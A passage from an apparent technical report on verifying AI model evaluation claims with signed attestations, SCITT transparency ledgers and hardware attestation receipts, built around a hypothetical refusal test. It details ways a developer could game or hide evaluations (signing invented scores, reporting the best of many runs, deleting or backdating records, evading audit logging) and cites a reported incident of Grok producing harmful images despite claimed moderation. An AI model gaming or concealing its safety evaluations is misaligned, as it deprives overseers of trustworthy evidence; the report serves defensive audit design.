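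Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the developer signed. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the reader to enter the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. The reader must therefore know, for example, which account belongs to the developer's evaluation team. They must also trust Sigstore and the login provider, and an intruder who takes over the account can sign as the developer.

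If a model is downloadable, readers can confirm that a signed score refers to the files they have. If the model is closed, they can confirm only that two documents, such as the developer's evaluation statement and an auditor's report, contain the same digest. They still have to trust the developer's claim that this digest belongs to the model behind the API.

### No agreed format for evaluations

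The example uses an invented predicate type because there doesn't seem to be an agreed one for model evaluations. The maintainers of in-toto vet a set of types for common uses and accept proposals for new ones. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a security vendor's list of the types its product supports, includes build records, ingredient lists, vulnerability scans and ordinary software tests, but nothing specific to model evaluations. The release notes for version 1.2.0 of the framework, reproduced in GitLab's *Go* module update, add or revise three types, none of them for evaluations. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, is meant to cover a model's whole life, from training data to individual outputs, but its summary doesn't list evaluation as a stage.

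The closest existing type, in-toto's test-result, has six fields: an overall result, the configuration, a web link, and lists of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed. autogov's *predicate* (2026), a software package that creates these records, allows only PASSED, WARNED or FAILED as the overall result. These values suit the refusal test less well than they suit a program whose tests should all pass.

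| Part of the evaluation record | Where it could go in a test-result statement |
|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | The statement's subject |
| Test set and test code | Files listed under configuration, each with a digest |
| Temperature and system prompt | Inside a configuration file, with no standard field names |
| Transcripts | Behind the web link, which has no digest |
| 470 refusals out of 500 | 470 names in the passed list and 30 in the failed list |

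A reader could recover the score by counting names, as long as every answer is either right or wrong. The format cannot record a harmfulness rating of 0.67, or that the model refused a request in three attempts out of five. The developer must also choose an overall result, although the format does not record whether 470 refusals are enough to pass.

Developers can work around most of this. Configuration entries can include notes and the contents of whole files, so a determined developer could fit the entire evaluation record into one. But two developers would probably structure the record differently, and a customer's software could then verify both signatures but not tell whether the two tests used the same temperature.

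Private predicate types have the same drawback. Kainan and Hershman defined one for their logs of coding agents, and autogov has its own for code scans, because in-toto has no standard type for those results. An agreed evaluation type would need mandatory fields. The item-level formats that evaluation researchers have proposed, such as OpenEval, would be a reasonable starting point.

Until then, readers have to notice what a statement leaves out. EvalEval, a research coalition that compiles published scores into "Evaluation Cards", treats every published result as a claim and every missing field as a claim the developer did not make. Signed statements can be read the same way. If a developer signs a statement that omits the temperature, it hasn't committed to one and can later name whichever temperature explains a discrepancy.

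### A small implementation: insideLLMs

insideLLMs is an open-source program for testing language models that can also sign the results. Its guide, insideLLMs' *Verifiable Evaluation*, starts from a completed test run, stored as a folder with the individual results, a manifest, a summary and a report. The user then runs three commands.

1. `insidellms attest ./baseline` creates attestations about the run in DSSE format and saves them in the folder.
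2. `insidellms sign ./baseline` signs them through Sigstore, using a separate program called cosign, and saves the signatures beside them.
3. `insidellms verify-signatures ./baseline` checks the signatures.

A fourth command compares two runs and reports an error if the model's behaviour has changed. A team could sign a baseline before an update, test the updated model, and block the release if the answers differ. The program can also attach SCITT receipts, the ledger proofs covered in the next section.

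The `attest` command works on a folder that already exists, so a developer can edit the results before signing them.

The identity check in the guide's example requires the signer's identity to come from GitHub's automation service but doesn't specify a repository or workflow. Taken literally, it would accept a signature from anyone's GitHub project. A customer who wants to know that a particular developer signed the result would need a narrower condition.

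insideLLMs gives no usage figures and names no organisation that relies on the program. It shows that one person with ordinary tools can sign an evaluation today, but it isn't evidence that developers do.

### If the signer lies

An invented score passes every check described so far once it is signed. CoSAI argues that signatures make attacks harder because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the claim and the one that signs it. This is a good argument for outside attackers, but a dishonest developer doesn't have to compromise anyone because it already controls its own test system and signing account.

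CoSAI calls its approach the claimant model. The reader decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, and then believes the claim. If the claim proves false, the reader trusts that signer less. The signature makes this fairer and more certain because it establishes who made the claim.

This works only if someone can discover the lie. With open weights, anyone can rerun the test, but random variation between runs can hide a small exaggeration. Suppose the model really refuses 440 requests and the developer signs a result of 470, or 94 percent. An auditor's rerun will probably come out close to 440. If the true rate were 94 percent, two honest runs would differ by 30 or more less than once in 10,000 pairs, so the auditor has a strong case. If the model really refuses 460, the rerun will probably be about ten short of the signed result. Two honest runs differ by at least that much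 about one time in five, so the developer can blame chance, and a single rerun can't show otherwise. With a closed model, the developer can also say that the model has changed since March.

The signer must also have a reputation to lose. A large developer can't easily abandon its name, and if its statement about safety is proven false, it could lose customers and bring in regulators. A reseller with a new account can open another one, and Sigstore makes new signing identities easy to create. Withdrawing trust can also be expensive for the reader, so a hospital that has built its software around one model may keep using it after the developer is caught making a false statement.

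Finally, there has to be a false statement. A developer can sign only the best of twenty runs, or quietly withdraw an unfavourable statement, without saying anything false.

The signing project has discussed how to prevent someone from deleting evaluation statements. One option is to have the model's own signature cover the statements published with it, so that deleting one breaks the signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues against this because adding a later test result could also break the signature, and people should be able to add results throughout a model's life. Instead, a customer can refuse any model that lacks a particular kind of statement from a particular signer. This protects against deletion only if the customer knows which statements to require. If a model had two refusal test results and someone deleted the worse one, a customer who requires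 only one wouldn't notice.

The claimant model seems strongest when the signer has no reason to lie. In one of ralphbean's examples, a company downloads an open model, its quality team tests it and signs the results, and the company's servers load the model only if that signature is present. The quality team and the reader of its results work for the same company, and the digest ensures that the model on the server is the one the team tested. A signature is much weaker evidence when a developer is advertising its own model's refusal rate to strangers, because the developer benefits from a good result. Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint similar to the company's, which admits, quarantines or blocks a model depending on the evidence that comes with it, but they have not yet published measurements of how well it works.

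### Having the platform sign

A developer has less opportunity to lie if someone else runs the computation and signs the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for training. It produces an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of what went into a model, based on the component lists that software companies keep for their products. Developers usually write such documents about their own models, but in AIBoMGen the platform that trains the model generates and signs the list.

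The developer submits a starting model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes through the data. A worker on the platform trains the model in an isolated container, which limits what a program can reach. The worker then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the digests in an in-toto record, creates the bill of materials and signs both documents with the platform's key. The outputs include the model's performance figures, so the developer can't enter better ones. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded digest.

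The extra work took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Hashing takes longer for larger files, so it would probably add minutes for a model of several hundred gigabytes, which is still little compared with its training time.

The larger drawback is that developers can't run their own training code, because they might use it to falsify the record. AIBoMGen accepts only approved training procedures, which currently cover classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) on tables and images in Google's TensorFlow software. It doesn't support large language models. Uploaded files can also be dangerous, since some model formats can contain code that runs when the platform opens them. AIBoMGen blocks the known route and isolates each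 job, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a job that escapes its container could still corrupt the process. The platform also doesn't check whether a dataset is biased or poisoned, so a bill of materials can be accurate even if the model is badly trained.

AIBoMGen covers only training, but the same arrangement could work for the refusal test. The developer would upload the model, and the platform would send the 500 requests, count the refusals and sign the total. This would compare with self-signing as follows:

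| | Developer signs | Platform signs |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The developer | The platform's operator |
| Can the developer invent a score? | Yes, but the false claim carries its name | Only by breaking into the platform or colluding with its operator |
| Can the developer hide bad runs? | Yes | Yes, unless the platform publishes every run |
| Who sees the weights | The developer | The developer and the platform |

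Readers would need a reason to trust the operator, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. An operator paid by developers would share some of their incentives. But it would know how many times each developer had run the test and could publish that number. The developer of a closed model has no such record unless it keeps one itself.

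The last row of the table probably describes the main obstacle for closed models. AIBoMGen keeps models in the platform's storage, and a developer that guards its weights is unlikely to hand them to an outside service. Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided trusted execution environments because of their cost, their dependence on particular hardware and their history of security flaws, but suggest adding them later. The platform could then run the test on weights that its operator can't read, and the hardware could provide evidence that the run took place.

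## The SCITT ledger: registering an evaluation record

A developer, or a testing platform that signs the results, can still sign conflicting records and show each reader a different one. A public ledger makes this harder by keeping one list of signed statements that only grows, so readers can see when a record was added and what else its signer has added. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for such ledgers, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust).

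### From website certificates to any signed statement

SCITT generalises Certificate Transparency, a system for website certificates first specified in 2013. A certificate is a signed statement by a certification authority that a key belongs to a particular website. If an authority makes a mistake, or an attacker breaks into it, it may issue a certificate for a bank's website to somebody else, and the bank may never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and the bank can watch those logs for certificates it never requested.

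A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. Laurie and colleagues, who specified version 2.0, expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that no log has recorded, which would give authorities a strong reason to log the certificates they issue. Laurie and colleagues also point out that the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the resulting general architecture, RFC 9943. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format of the ledger's proofs. Both came out in June 2026 as Proposed Standards, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The examples in RFC 9943 are about ordinary software, and the threats to software it lists include falsified test results. Its roles correspond roughly to those in an AI model evaluation, as follows.

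| Certificate Transparency | SCITT | The refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Certification authority | Issuer | The developer |
| Certificate | Signed Statement | The signed record of 470 refusals |
| Log | Transparency Service | The ledger's operator |
| Browser | Relying Party | A customer or regulator |
| Website owner who watches the log | Auditor | Anyone who checks the whole ledger |

A SCITT Transparency Service must add a statement to its ledger before it releases a receipt. The receipt contains proof that the statement was added, so a reader can check it without contacting the service. A certificate log, by contrast, can return a timestamp before it has added the certificate, so the timestamp is partly a promise to add it later.

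Evaluation records also have no equivalent of the web browser to enforce registration. RFC 9943 advises readers not to accept a statement unless they can find a receipt from a service they trust, but no widely used software rejects a benchmark score for lacking one, so a developer loses very little today by skipping the ledger.

### Registering the refusal test

Suppose the developer wants to register its March result. SCITT accepts any content, including the in-toto statement from the previous section, but it requires its own envelope, a compact binary format called COSE_Sign1. A developer that has already signed the statement in a DSSE envelope must therefore sign again. Written out in words, the new envelope might look like this:

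```
protected header
  algorithm         ES256
  content type      application/json
  key identifier    50685f...3232
  issuer (iss)      https://developer.example
  subject (sub)     urn:example:model:sha256:9f2c...41
unprotected header  (empty)
payload             the statement: 470 refusals out of 500, and so on
signature           79ada5...bae4
```

The signature covers the protected header and the payload. The mandatory issuer and subject fields identify who makes the statement and what it is about. The developer may choose any subject, and here uses the model digest.

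Registration then has five steps.

1. Whoever submits the statement logs in to the Transparency Service. This can be someone other than the developer, such as an auditor who has a copy.
2. The service checks the developer's signature and confirms that the required header fields are present.
3. The service applies its registration policy, the rules for what it admits.
4. The service empties the unprotected header and adds the statement to the ledger.
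5. The service returns a SCITT receipt. It can process many statements together and send their receipts later.

The registration policy largely determines how far readers can rely on an entry. To check signatures, the service needs a list of trust anchors, the certificate authorities or login providers it trusts to confirm who owns a key. It may then admit every statement with a valid signature or impose its own conditions. A ledger for AI evaluations could, for example, reject any record that omits the temperature, which would partly make up for the mandatory fields missing from in-toto's existing formats.

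The service must also register the policy and the trust anchors in its own ledger. It can change them at any time, but it must apply the latest registered version and give auditors enough information to repeat the checks on every entry. If an operator relaxed its rules to admit a favoured developer's incomplete record, auditors could see the change. But the operator still chooses the policy, and a service with almost no rules can conform to the standard.

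The developer can add the SCITT receipt to the signed statement's unprotected header without invalidating its signature, which doesn't cover that header. Birkholz and colleagues call the result a Transparent Statement. It can hold receipts from several services, and a reader needs to trust only one of those services. The standard also lets a reader check a single receipt and skip the developer's signature, which the service has already checked, but this saves little effort and means relying on the service's check.

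The SCITT receipt also limits backdating. A record of 470 refusals that first enters the ledger in June may carry a March date, but its registration time will be in June. The March date could still be true, because entries need not appear in the order in which issuers signed them, and the issuer may have had an honest reason for registering the record late.

### Rebuilding the root from three hashes

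The ledger's usual structure is the hash tree that Laurie and colleagues defined for certificates, with one leaf for each registered statement. RFC 9943 includes an example of a proof that a statement is in the tree:

```
tree size    8
leaf index   7
hashes       c561d333...f9850597
             75f177fd...2e73a8ab
             0bdaaed3...32568964
```

Counting starts at zero, so index 7 is the last of eight entries. Suppose it is the developer's record. The reader already has the record and needs the three hashes to fill in the rest of the tree. Abbreviating the hashes, and again using || for joining strings, the reader computes:

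```
r0   = HASH(0x00 || the record)
r1   = HASH(0x01 || c561... || r0)    covers entries 6 and 7
r2   = HASH(0x01 || 75f1... || r1)    covers entries 4 to 7
root = HASH(0x01 || 0bda... || r2)    covers entries 0 to 7
```

The supplied hash goes on the left each time because the record is at the far right of the tree. For entry 5, the second hash would go on the right because entries 6 and 7 come after it. The reader can use the leaf index to determine the side.

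The reader doesn't yet know whether the computed root is the ledger's real root, because anyone could make up three hashes and compute a root from them. The SCITT receipt therefore contains the service's signature over the root, and the reader checks that signature against the computed root. If someone has changed 470 to 480 in the record, r0 and the root change, and the signature check fails.

The receipt usually leaves out the root. Steele and colleagues recommend this because it forces the reader's software to compute the root from the proof. If the receipt included the root, poorly written software might accept a valid signature on it without checking that the proof leads to the same root.

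Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for 8 entries, and 20 are enough for 1,048,576. A proof from a ledger of a million entries therefore needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A proof from a ledger of a billion entries would need at most 30.

### Keeping the ledger honest

RFC 9943 requires a ledger to have three properties. Append-only means nobody can modify, delete or reorder the entries. Non-equivocation means everyone with access sees the same entries in the same order and can check that their SCITT receipts agree with them. Replayability means the ledger holds enough information for authorised readers to check that the service registered every entry correctly.

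An inclusion proof shows only that the record was in a tree whose root the service signed. The service could drop the record the next day, and the developer's receipt would still verify.

A consistency proof shows that a later ledger still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the ledger had eight entries and comes back when it has twelve. The service supplies one hash covering the four new entries, and the auditor computes:

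new root = HASH(0x01 || saved root || hash of the new entries)

If the result matches the new root the service signed, the first eight entries are unchanged. If the service had deleted one of them, it couldn't find a hash that would make the result match the root. The proof is this short because eight is a power of two. In an example from Steele and colleagues, the proof for a ledger that has grown from 20 to 104 entries needs six hashes, and a million entries would need at most 21. RFC 9943 requires services to provide inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. Without consistency proofs, auditors would have to download every entry again and compare.

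Consistency proofs don't stop a dishonest service from equivocating by keeping a separate ledger for each reader. Each ledger would grow properly and pass every proof, and readers would discover the deception only by comparing signed roots for the same tree size. Laurie and colleagues accept that a log can do this and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. RFC 9943 requires non-equivocation but lets each implementation choose how to achieve it, whether with trusted hardware, agreement among several computers, or other cryptographic evidence.

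Independent witnesses are one way to prevent a ledger's operator from showing different versions to different readers. A witness stores the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a newer kind of website certificate, calls such a service a cosigner. A reader could accept only roots signed by at least four of five chosen witnesses. To show two readers different ledgers, the operator would need four signatures on each version. At least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do.

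*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) lists other remedies, including having readers exchange signed roots, registering each statement with several services, and publishing roots on a separate public ledger. All of these require some cooperation between people who may not know one another. A small ledger of AI evaluations might have trouble finding five organisations willing to run witnesses, even though each witness only needs to keep one root and check about 20 hashes at a time.

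RFC 9943 also leaves one way for entries to disappear. If someone steals the key a service uses to sign receipts, the service can roll the ledger back to a point before the theft, set up a new key and continue. This makes sense after a real theft, but an operator could falsely claim a theft to get rid of an awkward entry. Anyone who holds a receipt for the missing entry could prove that it once existed, so developers and auditors should keep their own copies of receipts.

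As long as the developer's signing key is safe, the ledger operator can't register a statement in the developer's name. The worst it can do is admit records it should have refused, reject valid ones, drop entries or show different readers different lists.

### What the ledger reveals

Most developers won't want to publish transcripts of harmful requests, and test set owners won't want their questions in a public ledger. The payload can instead be a digest of the statement. The developer keeps the full statement and can later show it to an auditor in confidence. Some services go further and keep only a hash of each Signed Statement.

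A service that receives only a digest of the record can't enforce a registration policy that requires the record to include the temperature. The policy could instead require the developer to put a few settings that are harmless to disclose, such as the temperature and the number of runs, in the protected header, which the service can read. The service still couldn't check whether the transcripts support the score.

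Short or common inputs also need a salt, for the same reason a bare score does. Kamimura's draft stores a hash of each request sent to an AI system, and acknowledges that someone with a list of likely requests could hash them all and look for matches. It proposes limiting who can search the records, how quickly, and for how long.

Even if the contents are completely secret, the envelope shows who registered something, about which subject, and when. If a developer registers twelve statements about an unfamiliar model digest in one week, competitors will guess that a release is coming. The developer can hide the coming release by using a random subject until the model is out, then registering a statement that links that subject to the model. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that someone with access to both the ledger and nearby systems could work out the order in which an issuer built, signed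 and uploaded things.

The tree size in a SCITT receipt also leaks information. Steele and colleagues give the example of a ledger that holds only notices of security breaches, where each receipt reveals how many breaches came before. The same leak could be useful to readers of evaluation records. If a developer kept its own ledger for tests of one model, a receipt with a tree size of 20 would show that the developer had registered 19 other statements, even if it had never mentioned them.

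### Gathering the statements about one model

The subject field lets a reader collect what different parties have said about the same model. Under the digest from the example, a ledger might hold these entries:

| Registered | Issuer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Developer | 470 refusals out of 500 |
| 20 April | Audit firm | 441 refusals out of 500 on the same test set |
| 6 May | Developer | Correction: 440 refusals, after fixing 30 wrong labels |

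Under RFC 9943, an issuer that learns of a change should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The correction supersedes the March record but doesn't erase it, and readers can see that the developer made it 16 days after the audit firm's result appeared. Issuers may contradict one another, and readers decide which to believe.

The arrangement depends on everyone using the same subject. If the developer registers results under "example-model-2" while the audit firm uses the digest, a search for one subject will miss results registered under the other. RFC 9943 only suggests that issuers might agree on a subject. The model digest is a natural choice because everyone who has it will write it the same way, but it changes with every update and every new file format. A customer who wants the history of a product, rather than of one set of weights, would need another statement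 linking the digests. An outside auditor of a closed model also has to get the digest from the developer.

A shared subject also invites abuse. A competitor could register a false result for the developer's model, and the ledger would preserve it permanently. The registration policy could restrict who may submit results, but then the operator, or whoever pays the operator, could influence which criticism readers see.

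Readers also can't easily tell whether a search has found everything. A Certificate Transparency tree stores entries in order of arrival, so it can prove efficiently that a statement is present, but not that no other statement has the same subject. The reader must either trust the service's search results or download and search the whole ledger. Steele and colleagues allow for other structures that can prove an entry's absence, but the only tree their standard defines can't. RFC 9943 also doesn't specify how readers should discover statements or learn about changes. A completed companion draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), describes the common programming interface and was awaiting publication in August.

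### Registering the plan before the run

Birkholz and colleagues concede that issuers can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose. Registration proves only who produced a statement. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that SCITT's general architecture doesn't determine whether a claim has sufficient evidence.

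Issuers can also withhold unfavourable results, which seems the more serious gap for evaluation records because it requires no false statement.

One remedy is to register the test plan before the run. The plan would contain digests of the model, the test set and the test code, the settings, the number of runs, and a deadline for the result. The result would refer to the plan. If the deadline passes without a result, anyone can see that it is missing.

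A developer that registers every run in advance can still make twenty attempts and hope for a lucky score, but the ledger will show all twenty plans. If one plan has a good result and the other nineteen results are overdue, readers will have reason to suspect that the developer reported only its best score.

A dishonest developer could try to get around this by running the test twenty times in private, picking the best run, registering a plan, waiting a day and then registering the saved transcripts as the result. The entries would look just like those of an honest test. But the developer would have signed a false date for the run, whereas without a registered plan it would only have had to stay silent about the other nineteen. That difference matters in any scheme that relies on tracing lies to whoever signed them, but only if someone can expose the lie.

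Exposing a test that was run before its plan was registered requires something the developer couldn't have had before registration. The owner of a private test set could release the 500 requests only after receiving the SCITT receipt for the plan. This works only once, because the developer then has the requests. Alternatively, the test could run in a trusted execution environment that checks the plan's receipt before starting and includes the receipt's digest in the statement that the chip signs. Transcripts saved from an earlier run would then be useless, because no chip would have signed them together with the new receipt's digest.

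The developer could also register twenty plans on twenty ledgers under twenty names, because anyone can run a SCITT ledger and the issuer chooses the subject. To prevent this, readers would have to insist on a particular ledger and a fixed way of naming models. Even that wouldn't cover the practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* alleged, because Meta's 27 private variants would have had 27 different model digests. Readers would need to gather every plan by the same developer for the same test, and the registration policy would have to stop the developer from using several identities.

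Technical failures add a complication, because test runs do crash and a developer could report a disappointing run as a crash. A good plan would define in advance what counts as a failure and require the developer to register whatever transcripts exist. Readers could reasonably forgive one failed run, but not nineteen out of twenty. Someone also has to check that each result belongs to the plan it names. Tiltack and colleagues built a comparable check from in-toto and a policy program, but they had to add a test of whether the required run was the one on record.

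The remedy mainly needs a gatekeeper, because a developer with something to hide won't register plans if readers accept scores without them. Tiltack and colleagues mention Registered Reports as an established form of advance commitment. In this format, a scientific journal reviews a study's plan before the results exist. The journal can enforce this because it decides what to publish. A leaderboard, a large customer or a regulator could likewise refuse model evaluation scores that lack a registered plan. Until one does, the developers who use the ledger will probably be mostly those with the least to hide.

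### Two drafts for AI records

Several people have proposed ways to carry records about AI systems on SCITT. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's document list, showed 14 related drafts in July 2026, and at least eight concerned AI systems or agents. None of the titles mentions model evaluations. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and the IETF hasn't endorsed them.

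*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes records of AI agents' actions, such as making payments, signing contracts or opening regulated data. The company that operates the agent signs one record per action, with hashes of the agent's input and output. An independent "evidence custodian" runs the ledger. RFC 9943 leaves readers to judge which services to trust, but Emirdag requires the custodian to be independent and considers the guarantees void if one company does both jobs.

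The records for each agent form a chain. Each has a sequence number and a hash computed like this:

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash || previous chain hash || time || agent's name)

The custodian must reject a record that doesn't continue the chain, or that arrives more than 300 seconds after the operator's system captured it. If record 14 is followed by record 16, a reader knows that record 15 is missing. Evaluators could reveal missing runs the same way, by numbering every run of a test.

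An attacker who controls the system that captures records can discard an action before it gets a number, which leaves no gap. Emirdag underrates this weakness in arguing that a gap would reveal suppressed records even under such an attack. Emirdag also treats the chain hash as equivalent to a tree's inclusion proof, which is fair for a single record because the custodian signs its position. But showing that an old record still belongs to the current chain takes much more work, because the reader has to check every link in between. With a million later records, that means a million hashes, compared with about 20 for a tree.

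Emirdag has published only one version of this draft, in April 2026, with an expiry date of 15 October. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a commercial interest in the design. The *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) makes the record format free for anyone to use but keeps VERIDIC's ledger infrastructure proprietary.

Kamimura's draft is closer to the refusal test, because it records refusals in live service. Its stated motive is an incident in January 2026, when, by Kamimura's account, xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Under the draft, the AI system registers an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check. It later registers exactly one outcome, which is DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. The totals must therefore satisfy:

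ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

An ATTEMPT without an outcome shows that a record is missing or that the request is still in progress. This applies the logic of registering a test plan to every request. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), another of the drafts, pairs a permit issued before an agent acts with a closure record afterwards.

Kamimura acknowledges two gaps in the equation. If someone removes an ATTEMPT together with its outcome, the totals still match, and only the ledger's append-only structure can reveal the deletion. A request that the system never registered leaves no trace. In the current version, from 24 October 2026, Kamimura no longer claims that the method "prevents" selective logging, only that it makes some of it detectable.

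An auditor could find some unregistered requests by sending requests of its own and looking for their hashes in the ledger. If it sends the 500 harmful requests from an ordinary account, and the provider leaves out 1 percent of requests at random, the chance that at least one of the 500 is missing is about 99 percent. This wouldn't work if the provider recognised the auditor, or if it left out only the kinds of request that the auditor didn't send.

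Kamimura's draft remains active until April 2027 and has no known outside implementations. Kamimura's organisation has published a proof of concept but hasn't assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a set of these records as evidence.

SCITT itself has more working software. Microsoft's open-source scitt-ccf-ledger is a Transparency Service built on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs ledgers inside trusted execution environments. In June 2026, the working group submitted for publication a standard format for CCF's receipts. For evaluations, insideLLMs can already attach SCITT receipts to test results. A developer could therefore assemble a registered evaluation record from existing parts, but would have to choose the record's fields itself and persuade its readers to look for the receipt.

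## RATS and the Attested Inference Receipt

A ledger entry shows who registered a score and when, but not whether a model produced it. Evidence of the run has to come from the machine that performed it, and readers need a way to judge that evidence remotely. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles and messages in the IETF's general design for this. Several people have since proposed token formats for AI models that build on RATS. Of these, the Attested Inference Receipt comes closest to an evaluation record because it ties a single answer to a particular model.

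### One exchange

Suppose the developer runs the refusal test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A hospital that may buy the model wants to confirm that the machine is a TEE and runs the published test program. In RATS terms, the machine is the Attester, the hospital is the Relying Party, and an audit firm is the Verifier. The exchange has five steps.

1. The audit firm sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
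2. The machine collects measurements of its software, adds the nonce, and signs everything with a key that the chip protects. The result is the Evidence.
3. The audit firm checks the signature. For this it needs an Endorsement, usually a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The firm checks that its nonce came back, and compares the measurements with Reference Values, which the publisher of the test program has supplied. It then signs its verdict, the Attestation Result.
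5. The hospital checks the firm's signature, applies its own rules to the verdict, and accepts or rejects the machine's output.

The nonce shows that the machine signed the Evidence after step 1, so the developer can't reuse Evidence from an earlier occasion. It doesn't show when the machine took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may store values at start-up and sign them much later. A timestamp is an alternative to the nonce, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and must rely on an outside one.

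The developer could also obtain one Attestation Result and show it to every customer, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model. In the background-check model, each customer receives the Evidence and forwards it to a Verifier. The passport model suits a published score, but a sceptical reader may want to choose the Verifier. An evaluation record should therefore keep the original Evidence as well as the Attestation Result.

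### Why a separate Verifier

Software on a machine that has been tampered with can still report that everything is fine, so RATS has a separate party judge whether the machine can be trusted. The same idea applies inside the machine, where each layer checks the next. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system before running it. That program measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure the application. The manufacturer vouches for the lowest layer.

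The separation also saves readers work. Evidence differs between manufacturers' hardware, and judging it requires up-to-date lists of good measurements and known flaws. The hospital needs only the audit firm's public key and a verdict it can read.

In exchange, the hospital has to trust the audit firm, which could sign a false verdict. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious Relying Party first ask the Verifier to attest to its own software. This check helps against malware on the firm's computers but less against a firm that writes lenient rules.

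RFC 9334 also lets one organisation take several roles, so a developer could own the Attester, run the Verifier and publish the Reference Values. A customer who hears that an evaluation "follows RATS" should therefore ask who fills each role.

### What an EAT adds

RFC 9334 deliberately leaves the format of these messages open. RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), is a Proposed Standard that defines one. An EAT is a signed set of claims, each a value labelled with a name or number. The simplest example in the RFC has five claims: a nonce, the device's serial number, a manufacturer code, and the name and version of the device's software. Both Evidence and Attestation Results can take this form. One token can also contain others, which helps when a server has several parts that produce separate measurements.

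EAT makes no claim mandatory, and software should ignore claims it doesn't recognise. Anyone who wants tokens that strangers can check must therefore write a profile, a document that fixes the claims, the signature algorithm and the method for showing freshness. EAT also sets no minimum level of security, so a valid token is not always evidence from a TEE. Lundblade and colleagues note that some implementations keep the signing key in highly attack-resistant hardware, while others rely on simple software defences.

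### The fields of an AIR receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes an EAT profile for a single answer from one model. A program inside a TEE receives a request, runs the model, and signs an "AIR receipt" for the answer. Unlike a SCITT receipt, an AIR receipt does not involve a ledger. Tsyrulnikov works for Cyntrisec, which wrote the reference software.

The March 2026 version has 16 mandatory fields and two optional ones. The table shows them filled in for one of the 500 harmful requests. Its last column uses a classification that Tsyrulnikov added in the next version, from July.

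| Field | Example | What a reader can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | developer.example | Nothing, except a list of expected issuers |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:02 | Nothing; it comes from the machine's clock |
| Receipt ID | 16 random bytes | Other receipts, to find duplicates |
| Profile | The address that identifies AIR version 1 | The fixed address |
| Nonce (optional) | The auditor's random number | The auditor's copy |
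| Model name | example-model | Nothing |
| Model version | 2.0 | Nothing |
| Model digest | 9f2c...41 | A known-good digest |
| Digest method (optional) | sha256-manifest | Nothing; it explains how to recompute the digest |
| Request digest | SHA-256 of request 137 | The request |
| Response digest | SHA-256 of the answer | The answer |
| Attestation document digest | SHA-256 of the document the hardware signed | The document |
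| Enclave measurements | Digests of the software in the TEE | The same document |
| Policy version | policy-2026.02 | Nothing |
| Sequence number | 137 | Nothing |
| Running time | 2,150 milliseconds | Nothing |
| Peak memory | 18,400 megabytes | Nothing |
| Security mode | FullAttestation | Nothing |

Tsyrulnikov classes 12 of the 18 fields as self-asserted, meaning only the program's signature supports them. Readers with the right material can confirm the other six, which provide most of the value for an evaluation record.

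The request digest covers the exact bytes the program received. If the auditor's request included a system prompt and a temperature, it covers those too, but the program could have added a hidden prompt or ignored the temperature. AIR has no field for sampling settings. Tsyrulnikov considers adding such fields in a future version, but warns that readers generally couldn't confirm that the machine had applied the settings, because graphics chips don't reproduce answers bit for bit.

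The enclave measurements depend on the hardware. AIR supports Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. On Nitro, one of the three mandatory digests covers the application. On TDX, the three mandatory ones cover only the platform, and two further registers usually cover the application. The March version of AIR has no fields for those registers and the July version makes them optional, so readers who want to know which program ran need to require them.

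The security mode is the field most likely to mislead. In the March version it could hold any text, but the July version allows only "production" and "evaluation". Here "evaluation" means a demonstration set-up, not a test of a model. A dishonest program can also write "production", so Tsyrulnikov forbids readers to draw any reassurance from the word. The field's only use is to let an honest program mark its output as unfit for serious reliance.

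### Four layers of checks

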